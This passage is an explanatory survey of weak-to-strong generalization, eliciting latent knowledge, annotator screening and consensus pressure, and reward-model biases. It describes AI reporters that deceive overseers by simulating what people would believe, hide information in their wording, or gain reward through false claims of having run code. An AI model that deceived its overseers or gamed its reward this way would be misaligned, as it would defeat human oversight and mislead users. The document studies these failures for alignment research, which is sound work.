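In an image experiment, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The PGR was therefore $7.6/18.3$, or 0.42. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's verdicts would have a PGR of 0.

Across 22 language datasets, students nearly always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst for predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the task of a reward model. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

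The students also picked up their supervisors' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if they shared errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it continued to fit the supervisor's labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks with plenty of data.

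To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when the supervisor's label differs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss made results slightly worse for smaller students, probably because it made them more confident in poor predictions.

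Other tests changed the kind of errors the supervisor made while keeping its accuracy fixed. When the team flipped true labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In the most extreme test, the team wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss from around 0.8 to 0.05.

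Wen, Qiu and colleagues later had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters under a supervisor with half a billion, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on data about which chat answers people prefer, and had reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems brought no significant improvement.

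The 0.97 doesn't show that a weak supervisor is enough by itself, because the true labels helped to choose the method. The agents never saw those labels, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored them against the labels. A developer with only a weak supervisor could not run that search and would have to find a method on another task and hope that it transferred, as in the Sonnet 4 trial. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on which of a supervisor's labels a student should trust, also notes that earlier weakly supervised students fell short of models trained on true labels.

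### When disagreement means improvement

Students that improved more also tended to disagree more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for numerical predictions. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $f_w$ the supervisor's predictions and $f_s$ the student's, and let $d$ be the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions. Under certain conditions,

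$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

The last term is the "misfit", the student's disagreement with its supervisor. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount.

Ada, for example, mislabels 32 of 100 functions, so her mean squared error is 0.32 if "works" counts as 1 and "fails" as 0. A student that must give one score to each kind of function fits her labels best with 0.8 for sums, 0.2 for largest numbers and 0.8 for averages. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, so the student's error is 0.16. Its misfit with Ada's labels is also 0.16, which equals the difference between her error and the student's ($0.32 - 0.16 = 0.16$). The misfit comes entirely from her slips, which one score per kind can't reproduce. The student still inherits her misconception about averages, because one score per kind is enough to express it.

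The theorem assumes that the truth is among the functions the student can learn, and that training finds the learnable function closest to the supervisor. It also assumes that the set of learnable functions is convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. Every point on the straight line from the student to the truth is a blend of the two, so the student could have learned it. No step along that line can lead closer to the supervisor, because the student is already the closest learnable function. The angle at the student, between the supervisor and the truth, must therefore be at least a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth, which is the inequality.

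In experiments on synthetic data and molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit. This held even when Charikar and colleagues made the set of learnable functions non-convex, as it usually is when developers retrain a whole neural network.

A student can fail badly when it cannot learn the true function. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes a linear student that fits its training labels as closely as it can. The student's error is the error it would have had with true labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 6 when it can represent their largest error and 3 when it can't.

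A developer can't tell from misfit alone whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues reversed their experiment, using a less capable student and a more capable supervisor, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical without true labels, but the student improves on its supervisor by 3 in one and is worse by 1 in the other. Any rule for telling gain from loss without true labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of these situations.

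The guarantee also fails when we count right and wrong verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, the number of disagreements is the most a student can gain, rather than the least. The learner in the first example disagreed with Ada on 20 functions but gained only 12, because it corrected 16 of her labels and spoiled four. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) recover a similar guarantee for classification by scoring the predicted probabilities with cross-entropy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) remove the need for convexity and find that improvement is more likely when the student comes close to the supervisor's average prediction, which fits the idea that the student gains by averaging out noise.

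With limited data, the theorem holds only with extra error terms, which can be large. On one set of molecules, subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error gave −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error. The student's actual error was 1.39.

A student that can reproduce every verdict has no misfit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee it any gain. For the student to improve, something has to stop it from copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists what earlier theories relied on: a student with greater capacity than its teacher, stronger or different regularisation (a restraint on how closely the student fits its labels), or stopping training early. The gain can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes simple networks in which the student's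 error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to about a quarter. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve at all.

### Learning what a person would say

A sufficiently capable model might predict a person's mistakes as easily as it predicts the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on this problem (introduced in *ARC's first technical report*), is about how to get an AI to report what it knows. A model "knows" something in this sense if the information is somewhere in its internal workings, whether or not it appears in its answers.

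Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the report's main example. An AI guards a diamond, and people watch the room through a camera. Developers add a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it by rewarding answers that match people's answers. The reporter could learn to translate what the AI has worked out about the room, or it could become a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

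If people label every training example correctly, both reporters get the same score, so the data doesn't favour the honest one. If people make predictable mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it repeats them, just as the learner with Ada's misconception matched more of her labels than a perfect learner would have. The reporters can give different answers when a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera. The simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching would think so, even though the AI may have detected the theft.

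A skilled operator could serve as a better judge by staging thefts that fool ordinary viewers and labeling them correctly. The Center objects that the reporter could then learn to simulate the operator, who will still miss tricks that no person would think of.

Another reply is that honesty should be easier to learn, so developers could encourage it by penalising complicated reporters. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, and translating that should take less computation than simulating a person's reasoning. The penalty might well work for some systems. But if the AI represents the room as a vast number of atoms, finding "the diamond" among them could be harder than predicting what a viewer would say.

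The Alignment Research Center also ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives a possible way for each main family of proposals to fail. One family rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, since true answers should be more useful than a person's guesses. But a dishonest reporter could still pass useful information to the second AI in code, for instance through its choice of wording.

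These objections describe possible failures, because the Center wants a method that works even in the worst case. They are a good argument that training on human answers doesn't guarantee honest reporting, but they don't show how often it would produce a human simulator.

The evidence so far is mixed. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, the opposite of what the simulator argument might suggest. Training on a weak supervisor's flawed labels also made the correct answers easier to extract from a student's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A simple classifier trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy using the original model's activations and 78% after the model had trained on the flawed labels. Retraining the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

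*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested models that answered truthfully when a prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Classifiers trained on the models' activations for Alice's easy questions could recover much of the truth on Bob's hard questions, where the models' answers were wrong. The result is encouraging, but the method needs some questions on which people can trust the labels, and the researchers had trained the models to make the errors.

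In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched models' activations, without using labels, for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Across six models and ten datasets, the answers they got from this pattern were 4% more accurate on average than the models' own, and they stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer incorrectly. One of the AI agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used the same technique to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust. But a pattern can meet this condition without tracking the truth. Ada accepts that averaging functions work on an empty list and rejects the claim that they fail, so a pattern that tracked her mistaken beliefs would meet it too.

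All of these experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be with human judges. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues point out that their students had never trained to imitate small language models before the experiment, whereas language models spend most of their training predicting human-written text. When they made imitating the supervisor trivial, nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

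## How are annotators chosen and trained, and does making them agree make them right?

A model trained on human labels starts out with whatever mistakes its annotators share, so it matters how companies choose and train them. A company typically tests applicants, teaches its guidelines to those who pass, mixes questions with known answers into their work, has other people review their labels, and drops anyone who scores badly. At most of these steps, scoring badly means disagreeing with someone, such as a researcher, a colleague or the majority. The checks catch people who click without reading, but they can also penalize an annotator who correctly disagrees with everyone else.

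### From the entry test to removal

Ouyang and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers wrote the answer key for the test they used to choose InstructGPT's annotators. The researchers marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and labeled the quality of several answers to each of a set of prompts. They then measured how often each applicant agreed with them on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7, and named the groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement on each task and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

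A 75% cutoff is demanding. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a typical researcher might have narrowly missed the cutoff on a similar task.

The team also hired contractors from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These unscreened contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones, and both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. The test evidently didn't produce a more consistent group. This comparison isn't quite a fair measure of the test, because the researchers wanted people who notice harmful content, and agreement over all kinds of prompts wouldn't show whether they had found them. The agreement rates also don't measure how often the contractors were right.

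In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) set a stricter test for the people who would compare chatbots' answers. Applicants first needed at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so the earlier judges at this step were the clients who had accepted their work. Four of the researchers then stated their preferences between pairs of answers to 200 prompts. The test used ten pairs on which all four agreed, leaving out any that were too easy. Applicants had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time and explain each choice in writing. The team kept 29 of 1,000 applicants.

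With only ten questions, an applicant had to match the key on at least nine to score above 85%. Someone who guessed at random between the two answers would pass about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). The written explanations probably helped a lot to screen out guessers. The test would also turn away some good candidates, since a person who agrees with the researchers on 90% of such questions has about a one in four chance of failing.

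Using only unanimous items should keep most of the researchers' individual mistakes out of the key, but not the mistakes that all four share. Suppose two of the ten items resemble the question about the empty list, and all four researchers prefer the confident false answer. An applicant who judges all ten items correctly matches the key on only eight and fails, while one who shares the researchers' preference for confidence matches all ten and is hired.

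Li and colleagues call an applicant's agreement with the researchers "accuracy", although some questions depend on facts. A sample item asks for the best moss for a rock garden in the American Midwest. One answer suggests adding sulfur to the soil, and the other begins with the false claim that moss is not a plant. An applicant could look these claims up, but would get credit only for choosing the answer the researchers preferred.

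Once hired, annotators are trained to follow guidelines that define the correct answer, and the developer can rewrite those guidelines. When InstructGPT's contractors labeled training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful answer containing a false claim could therefore rank above a truthful but less helpful one during training and below it in the final evaluations. The researchers also answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, which gave them another way to pass on their own interpretations.

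More recent accounts come from people who rate Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, for which The Guardian spoke to ten current and former employees. One started work with less than a week of training, and another complained that guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. In April 2025, raters received new rules that did not count it as a safety violation when a model repeated a user's hate speech or lies, as long as the model hadn't produced the material itself.

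Since December 2024, according to the investigation, Google's contractors have no longer been allowed to skip prompts outside their expertise. They must rate the parts they understand and add a note about the rest. One rater described having to check answers in astrophysics and mathematics with "no knowledge" of either. Time limits make this harder. Another rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating an answer of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15.

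Companies also mix test questions into ordinary work. Scale AI, which sells labeled data to AI developers, says it measures how consistently its raters agree with one another and also gives them "golden" tasks that experts have already rated. It uses the golden tasks because, as it acknowledges, consensus doesn't guarantee correctness. These tasks improve on consensus if the experts know more than the raters or take the time to look things up.

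The answer key for questions that test annotators sometimes comes from other crowdworkers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether their annotators understood a labeling task. For one of their two datasets, they chose four questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier workers had given the same answer. This seems a sensible test of attention, since nearly everyone gives the same answer to such questions, but a researcher can learn little from it about an annotator's judgment on hard questions.

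The answers treated as correct can also come from other raters. One anonymous GlobalLogic worker said that after raters submit their scores, other raters score the same items, and those whose scores differ hold "consensus meetings". In practice, the worker said, the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one person's account, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google replied that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

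Casilli, a sociologist, told The Guardian that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway the group. A meeting can correct a mistake when one rater has found a source the other missed, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one when the mistaken rater is more forceful. Either way the final scores match, so anyone who sees only those scores can't tell that at least one rater had been wrong.

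The last step is to remove unreliable annotators, who are often judged against the majority's answer. For *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether sentences expressed positive, negative, mixed or no sentiment, and collected at least five labels for each sentence. After each batch, they removed anyone who had disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. Other workers then relabeled the removed workers' sentences.

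That threshold was lenient. A person who clicked at random among the four labels would disagree with the majority about 75% of the time, so the rule would miss many random clickers. It also wouldn't exclude a careful worker who had unusual views about a few sentences. The next step was stricter. When a sentence had more than five labels, the team kept those from the workers who agreed most with the majority. In the finished test data, more than half of the workers matched the final label over 95% of the time, partly because the team had selected labels this way.

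Potts and colleagues believe removing workers improved the labels substantially, "according to our own intuitions". They also admit they don't know why people disagreed with the majority. The possible reasons they list include inattention and poor reading, but also "a genuinely different perspective".

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. The papers often described how researchers recruited annotators, but often left out how they trained them, how they settled disagreements and how much the annotators agreed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract these details, and they approved the model based on agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61 between the model and their final labels, and 0.59 between people.

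### Who gets filtered out

A company that counts only agreement can't tell a careless annotator from one who is right about something the others have misunderstood. Suppose five annotators label 100 claims. Ninety are straightforward, but four annotators share a misconception about the other ten and also make a careless mistake on one claim in twenty. The fifth knows the subject and labels every claim correctly.

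| Annotator | Labels that match the majority | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | About 95 | About 86 |
| The fifth | About 90 | 100 |

If the company drops the annotator who agrees least with the others, it loses its most accurate one. The majority label on the ten difficult claims was already wrong, but while that annotator was there, the repeated four-to-one splits might have prompted someone to check them.

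*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) investigated who such filters remove in practice. It used two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers, people who give low-effort answers to collect the pay. One contains ratings of potentially harmful language from 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other contains answers to 16 questions about working life from 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers.

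The researchers tested three ways of scoring annotators from their labels alone. The first was an annotator's average Cohen's kappa with everyone else. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but adjusts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model in the tradition of Dawid and Skene that estimates how likely each annotator is to give the true answer instead of spamming. For each method, the researchers removed the lowest scorers and counted how many annotators this classified correctly.

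In the survey of crowdworkers, 167 of the 207 people were genuine, so removing nobody classifies 81% of them correctly. None of the three methods ever did better. With the harmful-language ratings, removing nobody is correct for 85% of people, and kappa and MACE could beat that only by removing less than a tenth of the annotators. Accuracy was highest when the team removed the lowest-scoring 2–4%. When it removed more, the methods often discarded genuine annotators with minority views, and the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine group.

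These methods work best against people who answer at random, but most real spammers didn't. Their labels were usually indistinguishable from other people's, and those who did stand out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A person who marks everything as harmless will agree with the majority whenever the majority says "harmless", so on many tasks that person can outscore a careful annotator.

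Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their labels. Annotators in both of their datasets were giving opinions, so the results show that filters remove genuine dissenters but not that the dissenters were correct. The "spammer" labels also came from earlier quality checks, which may have been wrong.

Evidence other than the labels can better distinguish carelessness from dissent. Someone who finishes a long fact-check in ten seconds has been careless, whichever label they chose. Written reasons help too. If an annotator writes "I ran it and got an error", a reviewer can run the function and find out that the answer key is wrong.

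### Pressure to agree

Annotators who know that a company scores them on agreement have a reason to give the answer they expect others to give. Suppose an annotator knows that a Python function fails on an empty list, but expects seven in ten colleagues to believe that it returns zero. She can expect to match a random colleague 30% of the time if she answers correctly and 70% of the time if she repeats the mistake. If her job depends on her score, the false answer is safer, and understanding her colleagues' misconceptions helps her predict which false answer to give.

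*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that workers with insecure jobs put pleasing the client above their honest judgment to avoid financial penalties. Direct evidence on how people respond to this kind of pressure is easier to find in sport, where judges score the same performance and officials assess the judges.

Figure skating judges avoid giving marks far from their colleagues', according to *Outlier Aversion in Evaluating Performance* (2004). Individual judges adjusted their scores within a competition to reach a target level of agreement. The spread of the marks also depended on how officials assessed the judges, which suggests that the judges were responding to the assessment as well as to the skating. The paper concludes that agreement may be a poor way to judge whether an evaluation system is valid.

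Judges can also converge without the threat of a penalty. In an experiment in Flanders, 23 certified gymnastics judges scored 30 vaults on video in panels of up to five. Some panels saw or heard their colleagues' scores after each vault, and others did not. Over the first 15 vaults, scores varied less within the panels that had this feedback. The effect persisted over the next 15, even when the feedback stopped. The researchers concluded that the judges were unsure of the right score and had treated their colleagues' scores as information about it, rather than conforming out of fear of standing out.

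That can be quite reasonable for an individual judge, but the panel gains less than the closer scores suggest. Suppose a vault deserves 9.5, and five judges would give it 8.8, 9.0, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.6. Their average is 9.2. If every judge moves halfway towards that average, the scores become 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3 and 9.4. For any set of scores $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$ and a deserved score $t$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

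The left side is the judges' average squared error, which falls from 0.17 to 0.11. All of the improvement comes from the last term, the spread. The panel's average is still 0.3 too low, and the deserved score has gone from inside the range of the judges' scores to outside it. An official who used the spread to estimate how far off the panel might be would be more confident after the judges converged, with less justification.

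Real convergence may do more harm than this, because judges who see one score first may move towards it instead of the average. Any error in that score then spreads to the rest of the panel.

### Training raters to be accurate

Psychologists who studied job appraisals spent years training raters to avoid two supposed errors. Leniency meant scoring everyone too high, and the halo effect meant letting a good overall impression of an employee raise the scores for every separate quality. Researchers could measure both from the ratings alone, by looking for high averages and strong correlations between qualities. Error training, as it was called, taught raters to avoid these patterns.

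The training changed rating patterns but didn't make the ratings more accurate. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that raters learned new habits, giving lower scores and making the scores for different qualities less alike, perhaps partly because the training made its purpose so obvious. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that error training had virtually no effect on accuracy. It cites work by Pulakos, whose *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (1983) had compared error training with training aimed at accuracy.

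Hedge, in *Improving the Accuracy of Performance Evaluations*, found that training raters to avoid rating errors reduced those errors but also made the ratings less accurate. Training in observation and decision-making made the ratings more accurate, even though rating errors stayed the same or increased.

Ratings with fewer "errors" can be less accurate. Suppose an employee deserves 8 out of 10 for both care and punctuality. A rater who has learned to distrust similar scores may give 8 and 6. These scores show less of a halo effect, but they are less accurate because some people really are good at several things. Similarly, a company can train annotators to agree closely without improving their ability to spot a false claim.

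Better training can raise accuracy and agreement together. With two common types of rating scale, raters' accuracy improved most when their training matched their scale. For one of the two, no other training helped. *The Development of Training Programs* also found more agreement among raters whose training matched their scale. Matched training probably helped raters understand what they were supposed to rate, which would improve both accuracy and agreement.

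The best-known successful method is frame-of-reference training, which gives raters examples of good and poor performance, lets them practise, and corrects them towards a common standard. *Beyond Rating Accuracy* calls the evidence that it increases accuracy "impressive", but points out that the traditional measures of accuracy all compare a rater's scores with "true scores" or experts' ratings. Raczynski (2014), for example, randomly assigned 66 essay raters to a self-paced or a collaborative version of the training. All the raters then scored the same 50 essays, and accuracy meant matching the scores experts had settled on.

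The result is less impressive than it sounds because the experiment uses experts' opinions both to train the raters and to mark them, so it can't show whether the experts are right. If experts overvalue long essays, the training will teach raters to do the same, and their measured accuracy will rise. The training may still be very useful where the experts are good judges, as they presumably often are.

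*Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) used a standard that depended less on experts' reactions to a performance. Actors performed two jobs on video, following scripts that showed particular levels of effectiveness on each quality, so the researchers knew the intended level before any rater watched the tape. Someone still had to decide how effective each scripted action was, so the standard still depended partly on opinion. For factual questions, a developer can get closer to the truth by planting a known mistake in an answer and checking which annotators find it.

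### Labeling after a model has labeled

Annotators increasingly start from a model's answer instead of a blank form. Munir and colleagues describe this as a shift from generating labels to verifying them. They report that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree with it.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance, with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 themes, such as family and friends as a motive for vaccination. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked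 as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose about 40% of GPT-4's themes. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Annotators were told that the suggestions came from AI but still accepted most of them. When the form highlighted the suggestions in advance, all five annotators accepted 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions.

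The researchers then used both sets of human labels as answer keys for GPT-4. They scored it with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's labels that are in the key, with recall $R$, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect score is 1. The model's labels were the same each time, and only the key changed.

| Theme | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against labels from people who saw GPT-4's list |
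|---|---|---|
| Average of all themes | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Community organisations: health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Community organisations: trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's average score rose by 0.32, and its score on one theme by 0.56, even though its output hadn't changed. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained 0.35 on average in the same way. A developer who used the assisted labels to evaluate either model would have been comparing it partly with itself.

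The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" appeared as a motive for vaccination in four quotes, fewer than any other personal motive. After people saw GPT-4's list, it appeared in 19, tying for second place.

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were generally more confident in their work but no faster. They took between 66 and 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Their performance on the hidden test questions didn't change significantly, so they hadn't stopped reading. But those questions were a poor test of their judgment on disputed cases, because Schroeder and colleagues had picked ones that were easy to agree on.

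The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. GPT-4 may have identified themes that people had overlooked, and there is no independent record of what each quote contains. The low starting scores on some themes suggest that the model and the annotators interpreted the categories differently. Seeing the suggestions moved people towards the model's interpretation, whether or not it was better.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, saw behaviour similar to the crowdworkers' in four experts on international policy. The experts used a set of 20 topics to label the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each labeled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.439 unaided and 0.715 with the suggestions.

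To get a sense of how large that rise is, suppose an expert accepts the model's labels unread for a share $c$ of the paragraphs and works on the rest as before. If kappa was $k_0$ without suggestions, it becomes roughly

$$k = c + (1-c)\,k_0$$

The two averages give a $c$ of about 0.49. The suggestions therefore had about as much effect as if the experts had accepted half of them without looking. The experts may instead have read plausible labels and been persuaded by them, which would have the same effect.

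Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the difference, but they calculated it as though all the paragraphs were independent, even though the data came from only four experts and four interviews. Kappa was higher with suggestions for every expert, though for one it rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. This would be fairly weak evidence by itself, but the much larger experiment by Schroeder and colleagues makes it more convincing. The two studies differ on speed. Choi's experts worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, leaving out one expert who had been interrupted.

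Suggestions can also affect what people leave out. The same four experts had earlier drawn up the list of topics. Two worked from the interviews alone and agreed on 27 topics. The other two also had a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. They mostly merged or deleted its suggestions instead of adding their own, and finished with 12. All four then negotiated a final list of 20, which included five topics the model had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which came up in only a small part of the interviews, but the experts firmly defended including it. People who only check a model's suggestions can reject bad ones, but they have to go back to the original text to notice that a topic is missing.

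## What do reward models learn from judges' labels, and what happens when they are optimised?

InstructGPT's reward models learned from contractors' choices between answers. Their loss was based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another and has no term for whether either answer is true.

Suppose a share $q$ of annotators prefers the first of two answers, and the reward model's scores imply a probability $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ that an annotator will do so. The average loss on that pair and its slope are

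$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above $q$, so the loss is lowest when $p = q$. At that point the first answer scores $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ higher than the second.

If 70% of annotators prefer the false claim that a function returns zero on an empty list, the reward model with the lowest possible average loss scores the false claim 0.85 above the truth and has a loss of 0.61. A reward model that gave the true answer a 90% chance of being preferred would have an average loss of 1.64.

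### How training enlarges a small bias

A policy trained on these scores can end up with a much stronger lean than the annotators had. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved. The ideal policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of giving one answer instead of another by

$$e^{b/\beta}$$

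where $b$ is the gap between their scores. Suppose confident answers score one point higher than equally good cautious ones, which means that annotators would choose them 73% of the time. If 10% of the starting model's answers are confident and $\beta$ is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and the trained policy gives confident answers 94% of the time.

This amplification is also why the method works so well when annotators are mostly right. By the same arithmetic, annotators who prefer true answers only 73% of the time could raise a policy's share of true answers from 10% to 94%.

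The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. This can miss a serious flaw that rarely comes up. For example, a reward model might rank answers perfectly, except that it gives the top score to any answer containing the false statement "I have run this code and it works". If 1% of the starting model's answers contain that statement, about 2% of random pairs include exactly one such answer. The reward model gets perhaps half of those pairs wrong, so its held-out accuracy is about 99%. But if the developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer contains the false statement 63% of the time, rising to 99% with 500 samples.

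A one-point loss would be hard to notice, since InstructGPT's reward models matched their contractors' labels only about 70% of the time. If the annotators also believe the false statement, held-out accuracy doesn't fall.

### Biases that reward models pick up

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for five such biases: towards length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each bias, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions showed signs of rewriting and differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

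Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The comparison is harder than most because the two answers in each pair have much the same content, but it isolates the features that a policy could exploit without improving its answers. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and lowest for list formatting, at about 15%, where both the reward models and the people strongly favoured lists.

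All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features' average correlation with preferences was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

A likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary data often accompanies real expertise. Annotators may have valued the expertise, but a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding the jargon. The study doesn't prove this, partly because different people labeled the training data and judged the rewritten pairs, so some of the conflict may reflect different tastes.

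The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the losing answer had one of the features. Average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although it rose slightly for lists and for agreement with the user. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so a developer using only that test would have seen little difference between the more and less biased models.

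### Labels from a model

Developers increasingly get preference labels from a language model, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One reason is cost. Another is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), far too many for a person to judge quickly, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. They expect each generation of AI systems to supply rewards for the next.

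The model that supplies the labels often works from a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI should behave. The developer can then change its principles without hiring new annotators. But the labels still depend on how the model applies those principles, which may differ from what the document says.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a case of this. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored behaviours, of which they used 89. Three models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, each ranked candidate answers under the constitution's guidance and also scored them on each behaviour. The researchers then fitted a reward of the form

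$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x,y)$$

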